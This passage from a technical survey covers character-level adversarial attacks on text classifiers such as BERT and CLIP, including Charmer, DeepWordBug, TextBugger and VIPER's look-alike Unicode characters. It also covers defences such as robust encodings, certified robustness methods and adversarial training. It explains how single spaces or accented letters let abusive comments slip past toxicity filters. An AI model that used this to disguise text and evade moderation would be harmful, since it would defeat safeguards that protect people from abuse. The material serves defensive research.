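Charmer fooled undefended BERT on every film review that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits. DeepWordBug fooled the same model 81.4% of the time with an average of 3.74 edits, and TextBugger 68.5% with 5.97.

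### What happened when the rules were dropped

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five rules that they attribute to both Pruthi's group and Jones's group. They call them the Pruthi-Jones constraints:

- The attacker may not edit the same word twice.
- The attacker may not change a word's first character.
- The attacker may not change a word's last character.
- The attacker may not edit words of fewer than four characters.
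- The attacker may use only lowercase English letters, which rules out spaces, punctuation and digits.

They then attacked both defences on film reviews with all the rules, with one rule removed at a time, and with no rules. Their rebuilt version of RobEn scored 83.9% on clean reviews, close to the 83.1% that Jones and colleagues had reported. The table gives Charmer's success rates.

| Rules the attacker follows | Against the corrector | Against RobEn |
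|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except the ban on editing a word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except the ban on changing first characters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except the ban on changing last characters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except the ban on editing short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except the limit to lowercase letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

With all five rules in force, RobEn performed as its inventors had claimed. Attacks succeeded on only seven of the 732 reviews that it had classified correctly (0.96%), leaving its accuracy at about 83%. The corrector's accuracy fell to about 26%, and undefended BERT's to about 3%. The search that Jones and colleagues used in 2020 had left the corrector with 53.2% accuracy on film reviews. The two groups trained their own correctors and used different reviews, but the drop supports the suspicion that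 the 2020 comparison overstated the corrector's robustness.

The rule about short words does not come from Jones's group, whose attacker may turn "the" into "thae". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on text encoders for image models, also lists the rules under both groups' names. The distinction explains why dropping this rule made no difference to RobEn, whose word groups already absorb edits inside short words.

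RobEn was not built for attacks that break either rule about outer letters. If "charming" becomes "xharming", which is neither a listed word nor an allowed typo of one, the encoding replaces it with the mask symbol. Changing an outer letter can also produce a different listed word, as when "bad" becomes "had", and the classifier then receives the wrong code. The attacker can therefore hide or replace the most important words in the review.

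The 5.46% success rate for editing a word twice is probably low because of how Charmer searches. Charmer tests one edit at a time, and the first edit inside a listed word usually leaves the code unchanged, so the scores don't show whether a second edit in the same word would help. Two inner edits can also turn a word into a string that RobEn doesn't recognise, so a program that tried pairs of edits might do considerably better. Like any attack result, the figure sets a minimum for the system's weakness.

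Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind give a false sense of robustness. This is a fair criticism of the corrector, which failed on most reviews even when the attacker followed every rule. It needs qualifying for RobEn, because Jones and colleagues guaranteed robustness only for a stated set of typos, and the result under all five rules agrees with that guarantee. A text altered in other ways is outside B(x), so misclassifying it does not disprove the guarantee.

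The set of typos that robust encodings were designed to handle was too narrow for practical use, because real attackers have no reason to follow its rules. "St.upid" had already fooled Perspective in 2017, the TextBugger program inserted spaces into words in 2018, and people who want to avoid filters write words such as "de-pres-sion". The rule against changing a word's first or last letter came from research on reading, but that research found only that such changes slow readers down more than changes to the inner letters.

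Charmer's 100% success rate may include texts whose meaning changed for people too, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked meaning with a program that scores the similarity of two sentences. Reviews altered to fool RobEn scored 0.88 out of 1 on average. One doubtful edit, from an attack on an entailment task, changed "likes" to "Yikes" in "Everyone really likes the newest benefits". But people can easily work out the original wording behind many of the edits, and the success rates are so high that removing a few doubtful cases would not change the conclusion.

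### Why a single space defeats the encoding

In one review, Charmer replaced the "u" in "astounding" with a space. People can easily read "asto nding", but RobEn encoded it as "also nothing", which replaced an enthusiastic word with a negative one. The encoding looks up each string between spaces separately, so it treated "asto" and "nding" as two misspelt words. It gave each the code of a group of words with the same first and last letters, and the most frequent words in those groups were "also" and "nothing".

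Regrouping the vocabulary cannot solve the problem of added or deleted spaces. Splitting a word produces two codes instead of one, and running two words together produces one instead of two, so the altered text can't have the same code sequence as the original.

The developer would have to change the encoding, for instance by joining word fragments before looking them up. But the program would then have to guess which neighbouring strings belong together, and RobEn was meant to avoid that kind of guess. "A part" and "apart" are both correct English, and only the rest of the sentence shows which the writer meant. In 2020, Jones and colleagues expected their approach to extend easily to attacks that replace words with synonyms, but less easily to attacks that insert or rearrange sentences.

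Spaces cause similar trouble for the corrector, which turned "ch rming" into "cold running". BERT might have coped with the fragments "ch" and "rming", but "cold running" contains no trace of "charming". Without any rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT behind the corrector and 1.47 to fool BERT alone. The difference is small and the two averages cover slightly different reviews, but the corrector clearly gave no protection against this attacker.

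### What covering more edits would cost

Edits to outer letters don't change the number of words, so a developer could include them in the attack surface and rebuild the groups. A word with n different letters would then have 52n + 26 allowed forms instead of 52n − 78, an increase of 104 whatever its length. "Miserable", for example, would go from 390 forms to 494.

The damage comes from the additional links between words. While the outer letters are fixed, there are 26 × 26 = 676 combinations of first and last letter, and no chain can pass from one to another. Once the attacker can change outer letters, these barriers disappear. A chain of one-letter edits then leads from "good" to "bad":

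good → gold → bold → bald → bad

The chain of words linking "good" to "bad" changes an outer letter only once, from "gold" to "bold". Because of that step, connected components would give "good" and "bad" the same code, which would badly hurt the accuracy of a film-review classifier.

Agglomerative clustering would probably keep two such common words apart. But with separate codes, more words have typos that fall into several groups, so an attacker would have more code sequences to choose from. The developer would lose either accuracy on ordinary text or stability under attack. RobEn already loses 10.1 points on ordinary text with the narrower attack surface.

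The size of the extra loss is an open question. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only groups built for inner edits, so the 88.93% success rate against first letters does not show how a version rebuilt for outer edits would perform. Handling punctuation inside words should cause less loss, because a program can delete it before the lookup, turning "St.upid" into "stupid" without extra merging. However, the same rule would also join the two halves of some correctly hyphenated words.

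Abad Rocamora and colleagues think training the classifier on character edits is more promising than putting a corrector or an encoding in front of it.

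## Training and certifying classifiers against any small edit

Spelling correctors and robust encodings both rewrite the text before the classifier reads it, and a single added space can defeat either. A developer can instead make the classifier itself less sensitive to edits. Some researchers have built classifiers that let a program prove that no small edit changes the answer. Others have trained classifiers on damaging edits, which is easier to do with large models but doesn't prove that they will resist every small edit.

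### Interval bound propagation

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) adapted a proof method from image recognition to text. The program calculates a lowest and a highest value for each number inside the network. These bounds hold for all the perturbed texts together, so the program does not have to run the network once for every typo.

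Suppose one number in a layer lies between 1 and 2, another lies between 0 and 3, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is at least 1 − 3 = −2 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. The program bounds each later layer in the same way, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed typo can change the answer.

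These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. In the example, the two numbers might rise together, from 1 and 0 to 2 and 3. The true result would then stay between −1 and 1, but the program doesn't track the connection and still gives a range from −2 to 2. This excess width can build up from layer to layer.

If an attacker may substitute any three characters, each position in the text might hold a different character. Separate starting ranges for each position would therefore also cover texts in which every character has changed, and no useful classifier could pass that test. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape. Let x be the numbers that represent the original text, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the changes that single substitutions make to them. The shape's corners are x and the points x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and so on. A text with three substitutions is x + d₁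 + d₂ + d₃, which is the average of three corners and so lies inside the shape. The program passes every corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest results, and uses ordinary ranges from there on.

An ordinary network would rarely pass, so Huang and colleagues also trained theirs to have narrow ranges. They added a penalty based on the worst scores the ranges allow and increased its weight during training.

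Their attacker can replace a character only with one close to it on the keyboard. Even so, the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three such typos. Jones and colleagues report that the network has a certified accuracy of 74.9% on SST-2 film reviews for up to three substitutions. The guarantee does not cover added letters, missing letters or swaps.

This method does not suit BERT. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that the method assumes a fixed-length input, whereas one wrong letter can split a word into more subword tokens. BERT also has many layers in which the ranges can widen. Huang and colleagues used a shallow convolutional network, which processes a text through a short sliding window, because it was easier to train for verification. They described scaling such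 proofs to large models as an open problem. Other researchers have since computed bounds for Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but only for attacks that replace words with synonyms.

### Voting over randomly shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023; the first author is a different Huang) avoids the problem of depth because its method doesn't rely on the classifier's internal structure. It classifies many copies of an input, each with a random part deleted, and chooses the most common label. The classifier is trained on shortened inputs because an ordinary one performs poorly on them.

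The vote protects against edits because many copies no longer contain them. Suppose an attacker substitutes r characters, and the program deletes each character with probability p<sub>del</sub>. All r altered characters disappear from a share p<sub>del</sub><sup>r</sup> of the copies, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. Only the other copies can vote differently. Even if every one of them had voted for the winning label and now votes against it, the label loses at most a share 1 − p<sub>del</sub><sup>r</sup> of the vote. It still wins if the rest of its share is large enough, which gives the certified radius:

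$$r^{*}=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1+\nu-\mu)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

Here r* is the number of edits the guarantee covers, μ is the share of copies that vote for the winning label, and ν is the share that label needs to win. With two labels and no preference between them, ν is 0.5. The brackets mean rounding down.

With p<sub>del</sub> = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and ν = 0.5, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the certified radius is 5. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.590, five substitutions can lower the label's 95% by at most 41.0 points, to 54.0%. Six could lower it by 46.9 points, to 48.1%, which might lose the vote.

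The same radius holds for insertions and deletions, although the program only deletes. These edits do less harm than substitutions. In the example, five insertions would leave the label with at least 56% of the vote, and five deletions would leave it with at least 91%.

Counting the votes of all possible copies would take too long, so the program takes a random sample and uses a cautious estimate of μ. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

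The deletion rate limits the radius, so a developer who wants a larger radius has to delete more of the input. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the formula gives a radius of at most 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90%, 68 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on detecting malicious Windows program files, where each edit changed one byte. On one collection, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median radius was 137 bytes, almost the highest possible, and certified accuracy was 91% for any 128 edits. These results do not carry over directly to text, because half a percent of a long program file still contains plenty of evidence, while half a percent of a 200-character news summary is a single character.

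### CERT-ED: the same vote on text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied random deletion to text and extended the guarantee to more than two labels. With several labels, an edit can take votes from the winner and give them to the runner-up, so the winner's lead can shrink by twice as much. The new radius is

$$r=\left\lfloor\log_{p_{\mathrm{del}}}\frac{2+\mu'-\mu}{2}\right\rfloor$$

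where μ′ is the runner-up's share of the vote. With two labels it gives the same result as the earlier formula.

The method could work on single characters, but in the experiments it deleted whole words and counted edits in words, separated by spaces. Turning "astounding" into any other string without a space is one edit, however many letters change. The split into "asto nding" that defeated RobEn counts as two, because it replaces one word and inserts another. The guarantee also covers edits involving a word's first or last letter, digits or unusual characters.

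The classifier was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The table gives results at a deletion rate of 90%, where the highest possible radius is six words.

| Texts | Average length | RoBERTa alone, clean | CERT-ED, clean | Median radius | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, by topic | 38 words | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 words | 2.4 s |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words | 3.3 s |
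| SpamAssassin, spam detection | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words | 3.3 s |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words | 4.8 s |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 words | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 words | 5.8 s |

The median radii set a minimum for certified accuracy. At least half of the SpamAssassin emails have a radius of at least six words, and the classifier mislabels 2.2% of all the emails, so its certified accuracy against any six word edits is at least 47.8%. For film reviews, the same calculation gives at least 38.3% against any two word edits.

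Spam detection suits this method much better than judging reviews. A spam email usually contains many signs of spam, so a tenth of its words is enough to recognise it, whereas a review may depend on one adjective or a "not". Word edits can also change the meaning, as Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". A guarantee that covers any one-word edit forces the classifier to give both sentences the same label, which must be wrong for one of them. Certificates for character edits have the same problem when one letter turns a word into another, but far fewer single-letter edits do this.

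Text length also matters. When the program deleted 99% of the words, a typical AG's News story had one word left or none, and accuracy fell to 25.1%, about the same as guessing at random among four topics. On SatNews, where about four words remained, accuracy was still 85.8%.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with DeepWordBug, which could misspell more words than the certificates covered. CERT-ED raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 49.9% on film reviews and from 80.2% to 94.3% on spam detection. As with MaskPure, some of this gain may only reflect randomness hindering the attack's search.

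The main drawback is the amount of computation. For each text, the program ran RoBERTa on 1,000 copies to choose the label and on another 4,000 to calculate the radius. This takes a few seconds per text on an A100, a data-centre processor, which may be acceptable for checking suspicious news articles but hardly for filtering every message on a large service. Using fewer copies is faster but makes the estimate of μ more cautious, which tends to reduce the radius.

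### A limit on how much each edit can matter

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a way to certify a text with a single run of the network. Their method, LipsLev, depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, which here means a limit on how much one character edit can change its output. Let g(x) be the margin, the correct label's score minus the next highest score, and let G be the most that one edit can change this margin. The certified radius is

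$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{g(x)}{G}\right\rfloor$$

If the margin is 2.6 and each edit can lower it by at most 1 (G = 1), two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, so the label stays the same. A third edit might change it.

The program finds G by calculating a limit on how much each layer can enlarge a change, then multiplying the limits. The first layer turns each character into a vector. Replacing a character changes this layer's output by the distance between the old and new characters' vectors, and inserting or deleting a character changes it by the length of that character's vector. The largest of these changes is the first layer's limit. The program calculates the later layers' limits from their weights. If three layers have limits of 1.5, 4 and 2, one edit can change the margin by at most 12.

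Edit distance compares strings of characters, but the later layers contain lists of vectors, and inserting or deleting a character may change the length of a list. The researchers therefore used ERP distance, which extends edit distance to such lists.

Ordinary training produces networks with very large limits. On film reviews, three ordinary networks scored between 86% and 89%, but their values of G ranged from 129 to 2,850, and the method could not certify any reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by its own limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or less. The method could then certify some reviews, but accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the more common label.

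They tested networks with one convolutional layer on four datasets. For each network, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| | AG's News | SST-2 | Fake-News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.8% | 69.7% | 98.0% | 74.6% |
| One edit: robust accuracy, from trying every edit | 62.1% | 45.2% | 92.0% | 67.4% |
| One edit: certified by interval bounds | 29.1% | 19.0% | 91.3% | 61.5% |
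| One edit: certified by LipsLev | 38.8% | 18.7% | 91.3% | 31.4% |
| Two edits: accuracy under Charmer's attack | 46.5% | 26.1% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Two edits: certified by LipsLev | 13.9% | 1.8% | 75.3% | 5.9% |

The Fake-News column covers only 50 articles, because the slower methods took too long to run on more. In a separate test of LipsLev on 1,000 articles, certified accuracy was 88.9% at one edit and 76.0% at two, so the small sample was not misleading.

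At two edits, the true robust accuracy lies between the last two rows. It is probably much closer to Charmer's figure, since at one edit Charmer's results nearly matched those from trying every edit. The low certified accuracy on three of the collections is therefore mostly due to a loose proof.

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per news story, while trying every single edit took 29 seconds. For a fake-news article, it took 0.014 seconds, compared with more than sixteen minutes. Interval bounds were less exact than trying every edit and also slightly slower, because the researchers had to run the first layers on every edited text to include insertions and deletions.

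For a single edit, a developer who can wait is better off testing the classifier on every possible edited version of the text. This works with any classifier, including BERT, although one news story can have 85,686 versions. With two edits there are billions of versions, and a proof is the only practical way to guarantee that none of them changes the prediction.

Networks with two to four layers had lower clean and certified accuracy than those with one. Extending the method to Transformers is harder still, because it would have to account for their tokenisers, and a standard Transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

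### Training on damaging edits

Adversarial training has no such restrictions, so developers can apply it to any network. In 2019, it raised BERT's accuracy against one edit by only 1.2 points. *Robustness in Both Domains* reports larger gains for CLIP, a model that gives matching images and captions similar vectors. Image generators use CLIP's text encoder, the half that converts captions into vectors.

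The training needs no labels. The researchers kept a copy of the original encoder and trained a new one to give each perturbed caption the vector that the original gave the clean caption:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{S'_i}\;\lVert f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_{\theta}(S'_i)\rVert^2$$

Here S<sub>i</sub> is a caption, S′<sub>i</sub> is a version within the allowed edit distance, f<sub>CLIP</sub> is the original encoder and f<sub>θ</sub> is the new one. The inner step searches for the edit that moves the vector furthest, and the outer step adjusts the new encoder to reduce that movement. A vector gives the network much more information about the intended text than a positive or negative label does, which may be why the method generalises better than the 2019 training.

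The search has to be fast because it runs throughout training. Charmer tests every position in a text, so the researchers wrote a faster search, LEAF. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the most damaging position, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging character. With a small version of CLIP, attacking 128 captions took 3.2 seconds with LEAF and 118 seconds with Charmer. After one pass through the training data, the encoder trained with LEAF was almost as robust, scoring 59.8% under attack compared with 60.2% for the one trained with Charmer.

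The main test used a larger CLIP model to sort AG's News stories by topic, without any training on that task. When Charmer could make one edit of any kind, accuracy was 44.5% with the original encoder and 63.3% with the new one. Training on one random edit per caption, without a search, gave about half of this gain. Random edits helped more here than in Ebrahimi and colleagues' 2017 work, where training on them barely weakened HotFlip. The new encoder also kept its lead when the attacker could make up to five edits, although it was trained on only one edit at a time.

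The drop in CLIP's accuracy at recognising clean images depended heavily on which edits the researchers allowed in training. When they allowed any edit, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Banning edits that create a new English word removed most of that loss and kept the gain on text. Without the ban, the encoder would sometimes learn to treat "cat" and "car" as the same word, which makes it worse at matching captions to images.

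The new encoder's robust accuracy against one edit is probably close to 63.3%, given how well Charmer did against the small convolutional networks. The gap between accuracy under attack and robust accuracy may be wider with five edits.

### Choosing between a proof and a larger model

The four methods protect against different attackers, so a higher percentage does not by itself mean a better defence.

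| Method | Guarantee | Edits covered | Model in the tests | Cost of checking a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (2019) | Certain | Up to three characters, replaced by keyboard neighbours | Shallow convolutional network | First layer once per possible typo, then about two runs |
| CERT-ED | 95% confidence | Any edits to a few words | RoBERTa | 5,000 runs |
| LipsLev | Certain | Any one or two character edits, on most collections | One-layer convolutional network | One run |
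| Training with LEAF | None | Any single character edit in the main test | CLIP's text encoder | One run, with no certificate |

On SST-2, for example, the 2019 network has a certified accuracy of 74.9% against three typos, while LipsLev has only 18.7% against one. Much of the difference comes from the choice of edits. A review has at most 206 versions with one keyboard-neighbour substitution, but up to 33,742 with any single edit. Testing all the single-edit versions showed that the LipsLev network was robust on only 45.2% of the reviews, so even a perfect proof could not have reached 74.9%.

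RobEn's exact robust accuracy covers a typo inside every word, while the three certificates cover only a few edits but allow them in any position.

CERT-ED offers the most useful guarantee of the four for long texts whose evidence is spread over many words, such as spam or fake news. It works with a modern model, loses little accuracy, and covers about as many altered words as TextBugger needed to defeat Amazon's service in 2018. For short texts, or for a service that can run its model only once per message, none of the four certificates combines a useful radius with the accuracy of a large model. Adversarial training is the practical choice in those cases, but the developer has to keep testing the classifier against new attacks.

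## Replacing letters with look-alikes: the VIPER experiments

A writer can disguise a word by replacing its letters with characters that look similar. In "!d10t", an exclamation mark, a one and a zero stand in for three letters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, offers far more substitutes, including thousands of accented letters, symbols and letters from other alphabets. A reader recognises "ĉ" as a "c" with a hat, but a classifier receives a different number for each character, and the numbers don't show that the two look alike.

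Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured how much look-alike characters harm language software and how well people cope with them. Their program, VIPER (short for "visual perturber"), goes through a text and, with probability p, replaces each character with a visual neighbour, a character that resembles it. VIPER makes these choices at random, without using the model under attack, so anyone can use it against any system.

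### Three sources of neighbours

Eger and colleagues drew up three lists of neighbours.

| Source | Abbreviation in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel images | ICES | "1" for "i" |
| Unicode descriptions | DCES | Cyrillic "и" for "i" |
| Hand-picked accented forms | ECES | "ĉ" for "c" |

For the pixel list, a program draws each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters on a 24 × 24 grid and records the brightness of every square, which gives a list of 576 numbers per character. It compares these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two drawings have the same pattern of ink and 0 when they share none. Each character's neighbours are the twenty characters closest to it. Some of them are different letters or digits that look similar, such as the Greek "Λ" for "A".

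The description list is based on characters' official names, such as "Latin small letter a" for "a" and "Latin small letter a with grave" for "à". Two characters are neighbours if they are named as the same letter in the same case. Shape doesn't matter, so "Cyrillic small letter i" is a neighbour of "i" although it is written "и". On average, only four or five of a character's twenty neighbours appear on both the pixel and description lists.

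The accent list has one replacement for each of the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters: the same letter with a mark above or below it. Eger and colleagues intended this as the mildest attack, one that readers would hardly notice.

The VIPER experiments attacked software with only the description and accent lists, because some of the defences use the pixel images and a defender who knew the attacker's exact list would have an unrealistic advantage.

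### How a small p alters many words

VIPER decides separately for each letter, so a word of n letters stays intact only if all n escape. The chance that it changes is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Word length | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 letters | 27% | 49% | 78% |
| 5 letters | 41% | 67% | 92% |
| 6 letters | 47% | 74% | 95% |
| 9 letters | 61% | 87% | 99% |

At p = 0.1, VIPER replaces one character in ten but alters nearly half of all six-letter words. At p = 0.4, only 8% of five-letter words remain unchanged, and the average five-letter word has two replaced characters. Longer words are more likely to be altered, and they usually carry more of a sentence's meaning than words such as "the" and "of".

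VIPER can also replace a word's first and last letters, or several letters in the same word, so it goes well beyond the attacks RobEn was designed to defend against.

### What people could still read

Six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, typed out the original text of sentences that VIPER had altered. The sentences came from the data for two of the software tests. Eger and colleagues used 60 to 120 sentences per condition and calculated the share of characters that people restored wrongly.

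The accented text was almost as easy as clean text. People restored 75% of the accented sentences perfectly and only 72.5% of the clean ones, because they made copying mistakes even with unaltered text. On the other two lists, they did worse as p rose. Even at p = 0.8, they restored at least 93% of the characters on average.

The description neighbours were easier to read than the pixel neighbours. A description neighbour is always some form of the original letter, whereas a pixel neighbour may be another letter, such as "b" for "h". The pixel list also covers digits and punctuation, and readers find a disguised number harder to work out from context than a disguised word.

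An error rate of 7% means seven wrong characters in a sentence of a hundred, and some of those are ordinary copying mistakes. This is good evidence that people can recover most of the text, but weaker evidence that they would read it comfortably, because the six participants were trying to decipher it and nobody measured how long they took. In Rayner's experiment on swapped letters, readers could understand the damaged words but still slowed down considerably.

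### Four tasks for software

Eger and colleagues then tested software on four tasks. For three, their main models used a version of ELMo, the language model that Jayanthi and colleagues later added to their spelling corrector. ELMo builds a word's vector from its characters, so it doesn't treat every altered word as "unknown". The original ELMo had vectors for 256 characters, and Eger and colleagues extended it to 30,000.

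The extra vectors helped little because ordinary English text contains few of these characters. After training on a billion words, the model had learned almost nothing about which characters look alike, and the vectors closest to that of "e" or "i" belonged mostly to unrelated characters, many of them Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

The table shows how the models did with the description neighbours. All losses are relative to the score on clean text.

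| Task | What the model does | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | Turns a word's spelling into a sequence of sounds | Inverted edit distance | Lost 40% at p = 0.1 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on | Accuracy | Lost over 40% at p = 0.4 |
| Chunking | Groups words into phrases, such as noun phrases | F1 | Fell faster than tagging |
| Toxic comments | Assigns up to six labels, such as insult or threat | AUCROC | Lost 30% only at p = 0.9 |

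The largest loss in any test was 82%. Systems without ELMo, including non-neural ones, were also vulnerable. Two established taggers, Marmot and the Stanford tagger, fell below 60% of their clean scores at p = 0.4, and other toxicity classifiers declined similarly to the main one.

The models did almost equally badly with accented letters and with description neighbours, although people found the accented letters much easier. A model whose training data rarely included "î" or "и" does not treat "î" as any closer to "i" than "и" is.

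#### What the measures hide

Toxicity detection appears far sturdier than the other tasks, but part of the difference comes from how Eger and colleagues scored them. They divided each score under attack by the clean score:

$$s^*(p)=\frac{s(p)}{s(0)}$$

Each score is shown as a fraction of the clean score, so 0.6 means that 60% of it remains. This allows all four tasks to appear on one chart, but they don't have the same lowest value.

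AUCROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5. If the AUCROC on clean text is 0.95, a drop to 0.5 is a loss of 47%, so the loss can hardly exceed that. A loss of 30% leaves an AUCROC of 0.665, which means that the classifier has lost 63% of its advantage over guessing.

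The pronunciation score exaggerates in the other direction. Eger and colleagues inverted the average number of errors per word so that a higher score is better. If the average rises from 0.3 errors to 0.5, the score drops from 3.33 to 2, a loss of 40%, although the model makes only one more error for every five words. The same increase in errors produces a larger percentage drop for a model that does better on clean text.

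Eger and colleagues warn that the lowest possible score depends on the measure and the task, so their results don't establish that tasks on single characters are the most fragile and tasks on whole texts the least. There is still good reason to expect toxicity detection to hold up better than tagging. Their toxicity model averages the vectors of all the words in a comment, so the intact words still count, while a tagger has to label the damaged words too.

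AUCROC can also understate the harm to a moderation service. It depends only on the order of the scores, but a service usually removes comments that score above a fixed threshold. If an attack lowered every comment's score by the same amount, AUCROC would not change, but many abusive comments would fall below the threshold.

#### Toxic comments at p = 0.1

Looking at individual comments avoids that problem. Eger and colleagues added up the probabilities that the classifier gave to the six labels and called the total the toxicity level. A comment with 0.8 for "insult", 0.7 for "obscene" and 0 for the other labels has a level of 1.5. At p = 0.1, with description neighbours, 24.1% of the toxic comments received a lower level than before, while only 3.2% of the harmless comments received a higher one.

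A one-in-four chance without any knowledge of the classifier is useful to someone who wants to insult others. But the definition counts every fall, however small, so 24.1% is not the share of comments that would have got past a filter.

The effect depended heavily on which word VIPER altered. Altering the "h" in "he" did nothing to hide an insult later in the sentence, while altering the insult itself could bring the level down from 3.29 to 0.11. Eger and colleagues listed twenty offensive words and found that VIPER had altered at least one of them in 55% of the successful attacks. They took this as a sign that such words matter most, but the evidence is suggestive at best because they don't give the same figure for unsuccessful attacks. At p = 0.1, VIPER alters any given five-letter word 41% of the time anyway.

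### Four defences

Eger and colleagues tried four ways to protect the models:

- **Training on perturbed text.** They ran VIPER on the training data at p = 0.2, using pixel neighbours, and replaced the clean examples with the altered ones. Higher values of p did not seem to help.
- **Image-based character embeddings.** An embedding is the vector that represents a character inside a model. Instead of letting the model learn these vectors, they gave it the 576 pixel values and kept them fixed, so that characters with similar shapes start out with similar vectors.
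- **Both together.**
- **Mapping to standard letters.** Before the model reads the text, a program replaces every unusual character with the closest English letter or punctuation mark in the pixel images.

The gains are in percentage points of the clean score, so a gain of 12 points would lift a tagger from, say, 45% of its clean score to 57%.

At p = 0.5, with description neighbours, training on perturbed text raised chunking scores by 17 points and tagging scores by about 12. It did not help with pronunciation, where a single unreadable letter can make the model miss a sound. Random replacements in the training data also helped, though less than look-alikes. The training therefore seems to prepare a model for partly missing words and to teach it something about the shapes of characters.

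The image-based embeddings had nearly the opposite effect: they helped a great deal with pronunciation but slightly lowered the tagging and chunking scores. The lower scores are surprising because these embeddings made ELMo's sentence vectors more stable. Eger and colleagues checked how often the vector of a clean sentence was closer to that of its altered version than to that of an unrelated sentence. At p = 0.4, this was true of 81% of sentences with image-based embeddings and 38% with learned ones. When VIPER replaced every letter, the figures were 34% and 1%.

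Using both defences together raised tagging scores by about 20 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. A likely explanation is that a tagger learns to treat similar shapes such as "e" and "ê" alike only if doing so improves its answers during training, which happens when the training data includes altered words.

The defences did not bring the models close to their clean scores under heavy attack. Even with both defences, chunking at p = 0.9 reached less than 60% of its clean score.

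#### Why mapping works for accents

Mapping almost completely undid the accent attack at every value of p. The reason is easy to see from the pixel arithmetic. Suppose a letter covers 40 squares of the grid, and its accented form covers the same 40 plus 6 for the accent. With ink as 1 and blank as 0, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{40\times 46}}\approx 0.93$$

No other letter is likely to be closer, so the program restores the right one. It also makes the same choice every time because each letter has only one accented form.

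This method fails on the description neighbours in two ways. Some have the wrong shape, so the program may well turn "и" into "n" and produce a new misspelling. Others have the right shape but the wrong size or position. A small raised version of the letter might cover 20 squares and share only 5 with the original, giving a similarity of 5/√(40 × 20), or 0.18. A different letter can easily score higher.

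One abusive comment from the paper illustrates both cases. Its correct toxicity level is 4.00, because it belongs in four of the six categories.

| Version of the comment | No defence | Perturbed training | Image embeddings | Both | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Accented letters | 0.11 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 3.57 |
| Description neighbours | 0.82 | 1.18 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 1.69 |

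Mapping gives exactly the same performance on the accented text as on the original, as it should if it has restored the text. It recovers much less on text altered with description neighbours, where image embeddings do better. Across the whole test, combining adversarial training with image embeddings beat mapping on the description neighbours in every task except toxic comments.

Mapping does a little harm on clean text because it corrupts foreign words and names that contain accents. It also can't fully repair "!d10t", because the exclamation mark is already a standard character and the program doesn't change it.

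A corrector that also uses the surrounding words could settle some doubtful cases. Keller and colleagues built a version of their BERT-based program that counts swapping look-alike characters as a smaller edit. They also paid 27 people to restore damaged sentences. Across nine kinds of attack, this version did about as well as the people, who again made copying mistakes on undamaged text.

#### A follow-up with a better eye for shapes

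In *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020) tried to fix the pixel method's trouble with size and position. They trained an image-recognition network to identify 4,378 characters, each drawn in eight fonts and two sizes, at various angles and with added specks. To do this, the network had to recognise a shape even when it was larger or tilted. They then used the network's internal numbers, instead of raw pixels, to find each character's neighbours.

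Three volunteers judged which neighbours of the English letters looked similar to them. They accepted 697 from the new method and 572 from the pixel method, or 67% and 55% if each method gave all 52 letters twenty neighbours. Many of the characters that Eger and colleagues used in the pixel condition of their human test, and in training their defences, may therefore have been poor likenesses.

Liu and colleagues also criticise the 2019 test of training on perturbed text, objecting that some of the test replacements had also appeared in the training data. Eger and colleagues state that their models were not trained on the description neighbours, but the pixel and description lists overlap. In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues divided the shared characters into two halves and used one for training and the other for testing.

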